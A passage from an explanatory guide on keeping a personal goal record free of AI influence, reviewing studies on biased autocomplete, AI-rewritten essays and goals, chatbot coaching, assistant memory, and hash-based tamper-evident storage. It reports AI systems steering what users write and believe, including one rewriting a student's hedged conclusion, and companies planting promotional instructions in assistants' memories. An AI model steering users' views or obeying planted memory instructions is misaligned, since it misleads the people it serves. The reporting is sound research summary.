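In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants before writing that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers had expected people who knew about the slant to resist it.

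Warnings seem to work better in other settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning gave people some protection when an AI then tried to change their minds in conversation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with an AI's help and then without it, and a warning about errors made them less likely to adopt its bias.

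One possible reason for the difference is that people can recognize a chatbot's argument as the chatbot's opinion and discount it. Autocomplete finishes a sentence that begins "In my view", and people may find it harder to be suspicious of a sentence they are in the middle of writing. Another possible reason is that people can look for a right answer when judging tissue samples, but not when forming an opinion on fracking. None of these studies tests either explanation directly. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each suggestion as people write.

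Knowing about these experiments is probably not enough for Lena. If she wants the January page free of suggestions, she should switch them off or use paper.

### Ordinary assistants and personal subjects

The half-point shift may not apply directly to Lena's page. The researchers slanted the suggestions on purpose, and no company is known to have built an autocomplete slanted against nursing. For the 2023 experiment, they also picked an issue on which people were unlikely to have entrenched views. Lena has spent years on her ward, so she may be harder to sway.

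Studies suggest that ordinary, unslanted models can also change what people say, though not necessarily in one political direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, a question close to Lena's. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it little or not at all for the text, and their essays resembled those of people who wrote alone. Among the heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the control group.

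People chose how much to use the model, so those who let it write may have been the ones with no firm opinion. There were also fewer than 30 heavy users. They said their essays sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

Light editing can also change the view a writer expresses. The same team had three models revise essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, sometimes with instructions to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently. A similar correction to Lena's page could turn "perhaps I'd leave if the nights got worse" into a settled plan.

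A person could correct the assistant's version. But in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT write a paragraph giving their opinion on a political issue. The researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their view, and they changed the text only 23% of the time. Many may have been happy with the paragraph, but to accept it they only had to judge it close enough, which is the same low standard people apply to autocomplete.

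There is less research on personal writing. The US National Science Foundation's repository lists one experiment alongside *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the main study. In the experiment, 200 people introduced themselves to others using an assistant that favoured suggestions about their interests, their work or hospitality. The results suggested that the assistant could change which topics people chose when describing themselves. Choosing those topics is similar to choosing which goals to write down, though the experiment did not cover what people wanted.

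In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in more constructive terms. Most people felt better afterwards, and the new version seemed closer to the person they hoped to be, but it also seemed less true to who they currently were and less their own. This would be a serious fault in Lena's January page, which needs to describe the nurse she is in January. The people in the study could compare the rewrite with their own version, but someone who writes with autocomplete has no unassisted version to compare.

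### Lena's page with and without suggestions

Suppose that Lena, writing alone in January, would rate staying in ward nursing 6 out of 7. Instead, the assistant suggests text about pay and hours as she writes her reasons, and she rates it 5. In October, with the assistant closed, she rates it 3. Her record shows a fall of 2 points, although her rating is 3 points lower than the one she would have given unaided in January. She can't see the missing point because the suggestions had already contaminated her baseline.

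One point is slightly more than the experiments would suggest. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 covers an eighth of its range, which on Lena's scale from 1 to 7 would be 0.75 of a point. But suggestions can also affect the October answer if she has them switched on then, and the two influences combine in a simple way:

apparent change = unaided change + (shift in October − shift in January)

Here the unaided change is −3, the January shift is −1 and the October shift is 0, so the apparent change is −3 + 1 = −2. The table shows other cases in which Lena's unaided rating would go from 6 to 3.

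| Use of suggestions | January | October | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| January only, lowering the rating by 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| January only, raising the rating by 1 | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Both times, lowering the rating by 1 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Both times, drawing the rating to 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The case in the third row is quite possible with an ordinary assistant. The revisions of the self-driving car essays used more positive language than the originals, and an assistant that wrote warmly about Lena's vocation might lead her to overstate it. In October, she would then find more drift than had occurred.

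In the fourth row, both ratings are a point too low, so the errors cancel out and the size of the change is right. The same cancelling can mislead Lena if nothing else changes during the year. Suppose she would write 6 every time without suggestions, but she always uses them and they always lower her rating by a point. She writes 5 in January, April, July and October, sees no change, and concludes that the assistant hasn't influenced her, when it has lowered every rating she recorded. More frequent checks wouldn't help, because each would contain the same error.

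The case in the last row is worse because it hides a real change. An assistant that steers people towards balanced statements, as GPT-4o mini may have done with the essays about money, could bring Lena to the middle of the scale whatever she felt. She might approve "I value my patients but also need a sustainable career" in both months because it is hard to object to.

Autocomplete can bias the written reasons in the same way as the ratings. If Lena's January page lists pay among her priorities because the program suggested it, she will think in October that pay mattered to her all along. She would normally take that as a sign that her wish to leave is her own, but here the influence she hoped to expose with the record would look like her own view.

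### A passing influence on a permanent page

Nobody knows how long the effect of slanted autocomplete lasts, since both experiments measured opinions soon after a single writing session. The nearest evidence comes from conversations in which an AI argued for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an immediate effect of 12.9 percentage points, of which 1.9 points remained 5 to 10 months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed 47 people for about two weeks and still found effects on their moral judgments.

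Writing may have some lasting effect on people's views even without AI. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), people wrote or debated from their own or the opposite political perspective, and their stated positions were still somewhat changed two to six weeks later.

If the effect of autocomplete fades at a similar rate, Lena's opinions should recover, but her page will still record the biased view. Suppose the suggestions lower her January rating from 6 to 5 and her view then recovers almost completely. If nothing else happens, she will write 6 in October. Compared with the 5 on the page, it will look as though she has grown fonder of the ward, and she might credit the assistant with the change.

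The experiments also can't show whether the effect would build up in someone who uses suggestions every day.

### An unaided page can also be wrong

Writing without help doesn't make a statement accurate, although the unaided 6 has so far counted as the correct answer. Lena might write the page in a hurry after a good shift. She might write "I want to be a good nurse and be happy", which gives her nothing to check in October. Or she might leave out pay because she thinks a good nurse shouldn't care about it, even though she lay awake in December worrying about the rent.

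In that last case, a suggestion about pay would remind her of something true. Although the two numbers are unchanged, her 5 would describe what she wanted in January better than her 6, and the fall of 3 points would exaggerate the drift.

Some research supports this more favourable view of assistance. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how AI affects people's sense of who they are, mentions work suggesting that writing assistants could help adolescents articulate their values. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people considered policy issues such as facial recognition before a group discussion. Of those who reflected with an AI's guidance, 30.1% changed their rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who had a static version of the exercise and 17.4% of a control group. The researchers say that the extra changes could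 reflect better thinking or undesirable steering, and it isn't possible to tell which from their figures or from Lena's.

The case for starting unaided is therefore fairly modest. Lena's own page may be vague, incomplete or too cheerful, but those flaws did not come from the assistant. She can still improve the page with help later, as long as she keeps the original. Naaman likewise turns to AI in his own work only after writing down his thoughts, so that he knows where the idea started.

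She can deal with some of the weaknesses without any AI. If she answers the same questions again a week later, without rereading the page first, she will learn how much her answers vary on their own. In the control group, 17.4% changed their rating, which suggests that some variation is normal. If she gives 6 one week and 5 the next, a one-point difference in October wouldn't mean much. If she mentions pay only in the second version, she will have found the omission herself.

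Many people have already missed the ideal time to write down their goals, which is before they first use AI. More than a billion people use language models every week, according to figures that Abdulhai and colleagues cite. Someone who has talked to one about their career for a year can still write a page unaided today, noting how long they have used an assistant and what they have discussed with it. The page won't show what changed before today, but they can compare their goals with it next year.

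## Goals drafted by or with a chatbot

A chatbot can write a person's whole list of goals in seconds, whereas autocomplete adds a few words at a time. Three preregistered experiments published in 2026 offer evidence on how much help is too much. In one, a model wrote the goals. In the other two, chatbots asked questions, criticised drafts or coached people through the task. The researchers studied whether people ended up with good goals and pursued them. A goal record has a different purpose, but these experiments are the closest evidence found on drafting one with an AI.

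### Goals that a model wrote

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions. The experiment had four steps:

1. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding and what had felt frustrating.
2. One group, chosen at random, then wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The web page blocked pasting, to keep people from using an AI.
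3. The other group received three goals that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had written from their reflections. The researchers had told it to write in the first person, as if the user were the author. People in this group retyped the goals word for word, so that both groups did some typing.
4. Everyone rated their goals. Two weeks later, 332 people returned and reported what they remembered and what they had done.

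The people writing their own goals first read a short explanation of the *SMART criteria*, a checklist that began in management. In George Doran's 1981 version, objectives were to be specific, measurable, assignable, realistic and time-related. Chi and colleagues used a common later version: specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Finish the palliative care course by September" fits this checklist well, while "Get better with frightened patients" fits it poorly because it has no deadline and nothing to count.

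In the table, a positive effect size favours the self-written goals.

| | Self-written | Model-written | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART score (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | −2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| People who acted on two or more goals | 72.8% | 46.6% | not given |

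Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the SMART scores, but human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap. Chi and colleagues measured *psychological ownership*, the feeling that a goal or text is one's own, with statements such as "I feel like these are *my* goals". In the theory they draw on, this feeling grows when people control something, put effort into it and know it well.

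The researchers had expected people to be at least as confident of achieving the model's clearer goals as their own, but they were less confident. People also remembered their own goals better after two weeks, even though the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

### Whether ownership explains the difference

Chi and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to investigate why people cared less about the model's goals. This method estimates how much of a difference between two groups is explained by a third measurement. The two groups were 1.52 points apart on commitment and 2.03 points apart on ownership. Based on the paper's figures, each point of ownership went with roughly 0.64 points of commitment. Ownership would then account for 2.03 × 0.64, or about 1.3, of the 1.52 points. The SMART score accounted for none of the difference in commitment, importance or confidence.

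The result is weaker than it looks, because people rated everything in one sitting and some of the statements were nearly the same. Someone who denies that "these are my goals" is unlikely to agree with the statement used to measure importance, that a goal "reflects what I truly want". The evidence on action is better because it came two weeks later. Ownership accounted for about a third of the difference in action, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true share could be close to zero.

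The feeling of ownership came before people acted on the goals, so acting on them can't have produced it. Chi and colleagues think this timing settles which way the causation runs. But the model chose the goals as well as wording them, and if it chose badly, people would have felt little ownership and done little about the goals for the same reason.

Suppose Lena writes in her reflection that night shifts wore her out. The model might suggest "By 1 June, I will apply for three daytime posts at clinics within 30 minutes of home." This is an excellent SMART goal, but Lena only said she was tired, and the model added the wish to leave. She would rightly give the goal a low rating for ownership. The experiment had no group that chose its own goals and left only the wording to the model, so it doesn't show how much the wording matters.

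Other features of the design may also have widened the gap. People knew that an AI had written the goals, and retyping 150 words of someone else's prose is tedious. People also reported for themselves whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal, which is easier to claim for a vague goal than a precise one. Even so, a difference of 26 percentage points is large, and about 29% of people dropped out of each group, so unequal dropout is not an obvious explanation.

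The loss of ownership was associated with a larger fall in commitment among people with low *self-efficacy*, or general confidence in their ability to get things done. The fall was 1.57 points for those one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy, compared with 1.01 for those one standard deviation above. Chi and colleagues consider the less confident group the most likely to ask an AI for help. This is plausible, but they base it on earlier research and did not measure it.

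It's also unclear how long the gap lasts. By the second survey, commitment had fallen by 0.41 points among people who wrote their own goals and by only 0.05 among those whose goals the model wrote. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, in which commitment to the model's goals was already too low to fall much. But an average of about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 leaves plenty of room to fall. A longer study might find that people become more committed to goals they were given, or that they forget them.

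An older experiment with 259 people is consistent with the main result. *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that a goal-suggestion algorithm harmed both the quality of participants' goals and their motivation.

In *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity*, Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues studied users of a Dutch walking app who wanted to change their default target of 2,000 steps a day. Of these, 230 set their own target and 236 let an algorithm set it from their recent activity. Compared with similar users, those who set their own target increased their weekly total by about 3,800 steps and those who used the algorithm by about 4,300, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the least active users, self-set targets had no detectable effect, while the algorithm's targets added about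 5,100 steps a week.

The app recorded the steps, which is more reliable than asking people. However, users picked their own group, and matching them with similar users cannot remove every difference between those who wanted the algorithm and those who didn't. The bigger difference from the experiment with GPT-5.2 is that everyone in the Dutch study had already chosen to use a walking app, and the algorithm only set a number. A person may be happy to let a program set the amount once they have decided what they want, but Lena's January page is mostly about what she wants.

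### Chatbots that ask and chatbots that suggest

The second experiment left people to choose their own goals and varied the kind of help they got. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, ran it in December 2024 with 543 adults in the UK. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes on a phone app, setting one goal and one if-then plan. The control version worked like a form. It explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, and people typed theirs in. The other four versions combined three features:

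- **Guidance:** A fixed script led people through the task one step at a time, with stock examples.
- **Suggestions:** The model GPT-4o replaced the stock examples with three tailored ones at each step. Someone who mentioned a marathon saw examples about marathon training.
- **Feedback:** The model checked each answer and asked a question if something was missing, such as when the person wanted to achieve the goal. In the version without suggestions, its instructions forbade it to give examples.

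| Average result | Form | Guidance | Guidance and suggestions | Guidance and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the goal (0 to 4) | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Quality of the if-then plan (0 to 4) | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Commitment, self-rated (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Intention to act, self-rated | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |

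Coders rated the measures in the first two rows from the text alone. Guidance improved both, and feedback improved them much further, but adding tailored suggestions to guidance brought no further improvement. The guidance script already included examples, so this comparison shows only that tailoring them did not help. It can't show whether people made their goals more like the examples they saw, tailored or not.

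None of the chatbots raised commitment. It is uncertain whether they lowered it, because the paper is inconsistent. The averages for the form and the full chatbot differ by 0.26, but in a later analysis the difference is 0.10 and not statistically significant. Intention to act was clearly higher with the plain form than with the full chatbot.

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that commitment may have been lower because people felt that the chatbot was taking over, or because the questions made them realise how much work the goal involved. In the second case, lower commitment could be a good thing. If a question makes Lena realise that the palliative care course will take both her free evenings, she is less keen on it but better informed. The experiment ended with the questionnaire on the same day, so nobody knows who went on to do what they had planned.

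### A coach and a questionnaire

A chatbot may also help simply by getting people to reflect, in which case a list of questions on paper might do as well. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested this in a preprint that has not been through peer review. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all in the UK and the US, to one of three ways of setting three career goals for the coming month:

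- **No support:** People typed in their goals.
- **Questionnaire:** People first wrote answers to fixed questions about their career so far, what gave them energy, their priorities and likely constraints. They then drafted goals and checked whether each was something they wanted or only thought they should want. The app made them spend at least 20 minutes on this.
- **AI coach:** People talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which covered similar topics and then worked out the goals with them.

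Two weeks later, people rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.02 without support, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with the coach. The coach's advantage over no support was statistically significant (effect size 0.33), but its advantage over the questionnaire was not (effect size 0.08).

This does not show that the coach and the questionnaire work equally well. The coach's lead over the questionnaire was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.37 either way, so the true lead could be as large as the 0.43 points by which the coach beat no support. The questionnaire's advantage over no support was also not statistically significant. In addition, the analysis covers only 323 of the 517 people, and 53 left the questionnaire group before finishing the first session, probably because of the 20-minute minimum. Those who stayed may have been more persistent than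 average, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it is.

The coach and the questionnaire differed most clearly in *felt accountability*, the sense that somebody would hold people to their goals. Participants reported more of it after talking to Leon (effect size 0.43). The mediation analysis attributes 0.15 points of progress to accountability, but the overall difference in progress between the coach and the questionnaire could well be zero. By the second survey, the coach's lead in accountability had almost disappeared.

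Feeling answerable to a chatbot may help someone get things done for a week or two. In a goal record, that feeling has the same drawback as the public promises in Rotterdam, and Lena would feel answerable to the kind of program whose influence she is trying to check.

The trial also measured *self-concordance*, the degree to which a goal expresses a person's lasting interests and values. People rated four kinds of reason for each goal from 1 to 5, and the score was (enjoyment + personal importance) − (guilt + outside pressure). If Lena wants to stay on the ward because she enjoys it (5) and believes in it (5), with a little guilt about leaving her colleagues (2) and no pressure from anyone (1), she scores 10 − 3 = 7 out of a maximum of 8. The three groups' averages ranged from 1.76 to 2.04, and the differences were not significant, so twenty minutes of reflection, with or without an AI, did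 not detectably bring people's goals closer to their values.

Self-concordance differs from ownership. A model could write a goal that fits Lena's values but still feels like somebody else's, and she could feel strongly attached to a goal she had set out of guilt. Adding the four ratings to her page would be useful. If "outside pressure" rises from 1 to 4 by October, she would have a specific change to ask about.

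### Why the results differ

The three experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the chatbots did different jobs. Suppose Lena's draft says "I want to get better with frightened patients." A program could respond in any of these ways:

- **Question:** "How would you know that you had got better?"
- **Criticism:** "This has no date, and your plan for the spring doesn't mention it."
- **Suggestion:** "You could take a course in communication, for example."
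- **Authoring:** "By 30 June, I will complete a communication course and use one new technique on every shift."

Lena still has to decide what she means when she gets a question or a criticism, but she only has to accept a finished goal. People who received finished goals felt less attached to them and did less about them. This fits the finding that feedback produced more specific goals than tailored suggestions did. The coach result fits less well, because Leon both asked questions and helped formulate the goals, and people still made some progress. None of the three experiments directly compared questions with finished drafts, so comparisons across them are loose.

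No one measured whether people's goals moved towards what the model favoured, which is the more serious gap for a goal record. The coaching trial comes nearest. All three groups were told to set career goals, yet 40.3% of the goals in Leon's group had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13.2% in the group without support and 10.6% in the questionnaire group. Fitness and health made up 15% of the goals set with Leon and about 1% of the others.

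Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné think the conversation may have uncovered what people really cared about. Leon had instructions to follow users' lead when they said that something mattered more to them than work. In its group, people with at least one non-career goal also had higher self-concordance than those with only career goals. But the results would look much the same if Leon had been more ready to talk about exercise and saving, and people had gone along with it. Those who typed into a form may also have followed the instructions more closely. The researchers didn't ask anyone for their goals before the conversation, so they have no baseline for choosing between these explanations.

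A better test would apply the design of the autocomplete experiments to goals. Researchers would first collect people's own goals, then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that emphasizes either pay or service.

A low rating for ownership is a good reason to distrust a goal, but a high rating is weak evidence that the goal came from the person. Chi and colleagues recommend that apps ask people "Does this feel like your goal?" and that a model refine a person's draft instead of producing the first one. Both are sensible ways to keep people motivated, though the study tested neither. Its participants could easily tell that the model's goals were not their own. They rated their sense of authorship at 36 out of 100 on average, against 95 for people who had written their goals. But the people who wrote with slanted autocomplete mostly did not notice any influence. If a model's edits leave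 Lena feeling that every word is hers, she will be more likely to act on the page and less likely to notice what the model changed.

### A drafting procedure

If Lena writes two versions of her goals, she can benefit from criticism and still keep a baseline she wrote without help. The steps below combine what the experiments tested with some guesswork.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Answer fixed questions alone, on paper or with suggestions switched off. | Partly tested. People acted more on goals they wrote themselves, and suggested text can shift the views people express. The questionnaire had no clear effect on progress. |
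| 2. Date this version and put it away before anyone comments on it. | Inferred. |
| 3. Ask for questions and criticism, but no goals, examples or wording. | Partly tested. Feedback made goals more specific. Its effect on what people chose is unknown. |
| 4. Write a second version in your own words. | Inferred. In the feedback experiment, the model recorded the final goal, with instructions to add nothing. |
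| 5. Keep both versions, and compare later answers with the first. | Inferred. |

The questions in the coaching trial are a reasonable model for the first step, especially the check on whether she wants each goal or just thinks she should want it. Their wording will influence her answers too. But if she answers the same list in October, the influence should be about the same both times, whereas a chatbot would ask different questions in each conversation.

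For the third step, she could borrow from the feedback chatbot's instructions and write: "Ask me one question at a time about anything vague or contradictory. Don't suggest goals, examples or wording." Even then, she should watch for questions that suggest an answer, such as whether she wants better hours or better pay.

The feedback chatbot based its questions on the SMART criteria, so it kept asking until each goal had a date and a measurable result. That is fine for the palliative care course, but if Lena applied the criteria to the whole page, she would have to turn "I like working out what a frightened patient needs" into something countable or delete it. She would do better to use them only for her targets and leave her reasons as they are.

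This step conflicts with the earlier advice not to show the page to the assistant before the first comparison. Asking a friend or using a printed checklist avoids the conflict. If she wants a chatbot's criticism, she can use a different program from her usual assistant, with memory switched off, and keep a copy of its questions. The chatbot may still influence her, but it can affect only the second version.

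The second version is better for acting on because it has the dates and plans. The first should be the baseline for October, even if it is vaguer and less well written, because the help may have influenced the second. Lena can also compare the two January versions. If pay appears only in the second, she can ask herself whether a question reminded her of a real worry or gave her a new one.

### People who find writing hard

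The procedure suits people who write easily, but many people find writing hard. Some have dyslexia or a condition that makes typing painful, some left school early, and some are asked to write in a language they use only at work. None of the experiments above looked at these groups, so what follows is inference. The self-efficacy result is a reason to be cautious about giving them a finished draft, but it may not apply to people who have trouble with spelling rather than confidence.

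A goal record doesn't need to be well written. Five short lines with spelling mistakes are a good baseline if the writer will still understand them months later. People should write in the language they are most comfortable in, even if they talk to the assistant in another. They can have the page translated later, but they should keep the original, because a translation can lose the difference between "I'd like to leave" and "I could imagine leaving".

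Speaking may be easier than writing. Someone can read the questions aloud, answer them into a phone and keep the recording. Dictation software can produce a text version, but some programs also tidy up the sentences. In that case the recording is the baseline, and it includes hesitations that a clean transcript would leave out.

A human helper can also write down the answers. Helpers have opinions too, and a person may hold back in front of a relative or say what a social worker seems to want to hear. The best helper has no stake in the decision, which would probably rule out Lena's manager and the sister who hopes she will stay in town. The helper should read out the fixed questions, write the answers word for word, and read them back for correction. They should also write down their name and anything they explained or suggested.

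A few people will realistically write the page with an AI's help or not at all, and for them an assisted page is still worth having. It should record which program helped and how, and include whatever the person typed or said before the program replied, even if that was only "I'm tired of nights but I like the patients."

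## Keeping the record where no one can change it unnoticed

Lena now has two January pages to store, the one she wrote alone and the one she revised after criticism. Since people will defend answers that someone else has falsified, she can't count on spotting a change when she reads the first page in October. So she has to decide on the page's *custody*, meaning who stores it and who can read, change or delete it. Ideally the page would be *tamper-evident*, meaning she could detect any later change even if she couldn't prevent it.

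If she makes no arrangement at all, the only record of her goals may be whatever her assistant remembers about her.

### Goals in an assistant's memory

Three help pages describe how this works in practice: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The details differ by plan and country, and the companies change them often. In the second half of 2026 the main features were these:

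| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini's saved info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Mostly ChatGPT, from chats, files and connected apps | Mostly Claude, as the user chats | The user types it, or asks Gemini to save something |
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave things out, and on some accounts a list of saved memories | Every topic Claude has stored | Every saved entry |
| What the user can edit | The summary and saved memories, where those controls are available | Any topic | Any entry |
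| What deleting a chat does | May leave a saved memory from that chat in place | Leaves memories from that chat in place | Not stated |

Only the feature in the Gemini column is close to a goal record, because Lena could type her own sentences into the box. But anyone who opens her account, including Lena, can edit an entry, and Google's instructions don't mention a history of earlier wordings. OpenAI offers version history for saved memories on some plans. Anthropic logs certain administrative changes for its Enterprise customers, but not members' edits to their own memories.

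ChatGPT and Claude mostly store their own descriptions of the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude keeps these as short files and by default leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religious belief and politics. If Lena became a nurse because of her faith, Claude would leave out that reason unless she changed the setting.

Pasting the whole page into an assistant's memory may not preserve its wording. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, when a user imports text from another assistant, Claude selects key information and may drop personal details unrelated to work. "I like working out what a frightened patient needs" could become "works on a hospital ward". Gemini's import tool starts from a summary that the user's previous assistant wrote, according to Google's *Make the switch*.

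A more basic problem is that these companies want memory to change. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rewrites what ChatGPT remembers as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed after the trip to say that they went. OpenAI began rolling out the current version on 4 June 2026, and the technology site Thurrott quotes the company's complaint that older saved memories went stale and could contradict one another. Constant updating, like tracking a user's behaviour, keeps an assistant useful but could erase the record of what Lena wanted in January.

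The chats are a better record than the memory, because they contain what she typed. She could paste the January page into a chat and download her history in October. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take seven days to arrive, the download link from the settings page expires after 24 hours, and an export can't bring back deleted chats. Google says Gemini deletes activity older than 18 months unless the user changes the setting, so by default the page would still be there in October but not for a review two years later. Keeping the page in her chat history also means the assistant may use it.

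Other people can also add to an assistant's memory without the user knowing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memories through outside content. Microsoft notes that success varied by assistant and over time. The companies were trying to promote themselves, not to change anyone's career goals, but these attempts give Lena another reason to keep her page outside the assistant's memory.

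### A public log for website certificates

Website owners have a similar problem with records that someone might falsify. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a *certificate*, a digital document stating which cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain. An organisation called a certification authority signs it. If an authority mistakenly gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's domain, the criminal can pass off a fake site as the real one. The bank may not find out, because nothing on its own site has changed.

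Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that list certificates as authorities issue them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 experimental specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how such a log should work. Anyone can submit a valid certificate or read the entries. A bank, for example, can regularly check the new entries for certificates it never requested. The log can't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but it gives the bank a way to detect one.

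This only works if the people running the log can't remove an entry unnoticed. The log uses hashes so that readers can check for removed entries without downloading the whole log every day and comparing it with the previous day's copy, which would be far too slow.

A *cryptographic hash* function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces hashes of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Cryptographic hash functions are also designed to make it infeasible to work out an unknown file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

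### Four certificates in a tree

Suppose a log contains four certificates. The log hashes each one, giving A, B, C and D. It joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB, and does the same with C and D to get CD. Finally it hashes AB and CD together to get a single value, the *root*. This arrangement is a *Merkle tree*:

```
            root
           /    \
         AB      CD
        /  \    /  \
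       A    B  C    D
```

If someone changes the third certificate, C changes, so CD changes, and so does the root. A reader who has kept the root's 64 characters can therefore detect a change to any of the four certificates.

Now suppose a browser has the third certificate and the root, and wants to know whether that certificate is in the log. The log sends it just two hashes, D and AB, which make up an *inclusion proof*. The browser then does three sums:

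1. It hashes the certificate to get C.
2. It joins C and D and hashes them to get CD.
3. It joins AB and CD and hashes them.

If the result matches the root, the certificate is in the log, and the browser can confirm this without seeing the other three. With four entries this saves little work, but a proof needs only one more hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of about a million certificates (2²⁰), a proof needs 20 hashes.

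A similar calculation shows whether earlier entries in the log have been changed. Suppose the log held only the first three certificates yesterday, when its root was the hash of AB and C, and holds four today. The log sends AB, C and D, and a reader uses the first two to rebuild yesterday's root and all three to rebuild today's. If both match the roots the log published, the first three entries are unchanged and only one has been added. Laurie and colleagues call this a *consistency proof*.

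The specification also adds one byte in front of each certificate before hashing it and a different byte in front of each joined pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a certificate.

When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't produce one, the receipt is evidence that the log has misbehaved. But a dishonest operator could still show the bank one list and the browser another, each consistent from day to day. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues treat each log as something people have to trust, and leave remedies to other work. People could detect the differing lists by comparing the roots the log gave them.

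The bank can recognise a false certificate on sight because it knows which ones it asked for, but in October Lena may not remember whether she ranked pay second or fifth.

### Hashing and dating the January page

Lena can't put her page in one of these logs because they accept only certificates from recognised authorities. But Laurie and colleagues point out that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. She can use parts of it herself by keeping the text private and giving other people only its hash.

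If the text is short, somebody could guess it. Suppose the file contains only "staying in ward nursing: 6". Anyone who has the hash and knows the wording can hash the line with each of the seven possible ratings and see which one matches. If the file also includes her five ratings for patients, colleagues, skill, hours and pay, there are 7⁶, or 117,649, possible files, and an ordinary laptop can try them all in under a second.

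Lena can fix this by adding a random value to the file before hashing it, such as 32 characters drawn at random from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. There are 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such strings, so trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Lena has to keep the random value with the text because she can't reproduce the hash without it.

To show when the page existed, she needs a date from someone else, since anyone can change the date on a computer file. RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, describes a *trusted timestamp*:

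1. Lena's computer sends the hash of her file to a timestamping service.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the two together.
3. She stores the signed receipt with her page.
4. In October, she hashes the file again, compares the result with the hash in the receipt and checks the service's signature.

The service never sees the text. It could put a false date on a receipt, but if Lena used two unrelated services, both would have to be dishonest or badly run for a false date to go unnoticed.

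She also needs to protect later changes. In April she writes a dated note explaining why tiredness now matters more to her. She can link it to the January page with a *hash chain*, in which each file contains the hash of the one before:

- January hash = hash of (January page + random value)
- April hash = hash of (January hash + April note + new random value)
- October hash = hash of (April hash + October answers + new random value)

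If she then edits the January page, its hash no longer matches the one inside the April file. A chain kept entirely on her own laptop wouldn't prove much, because she could edit January and recalculate the later hashes to make the chain consistent again. She needs a timestamp each time she adds a file, so that a recalculated April hash would not match the April receipt.

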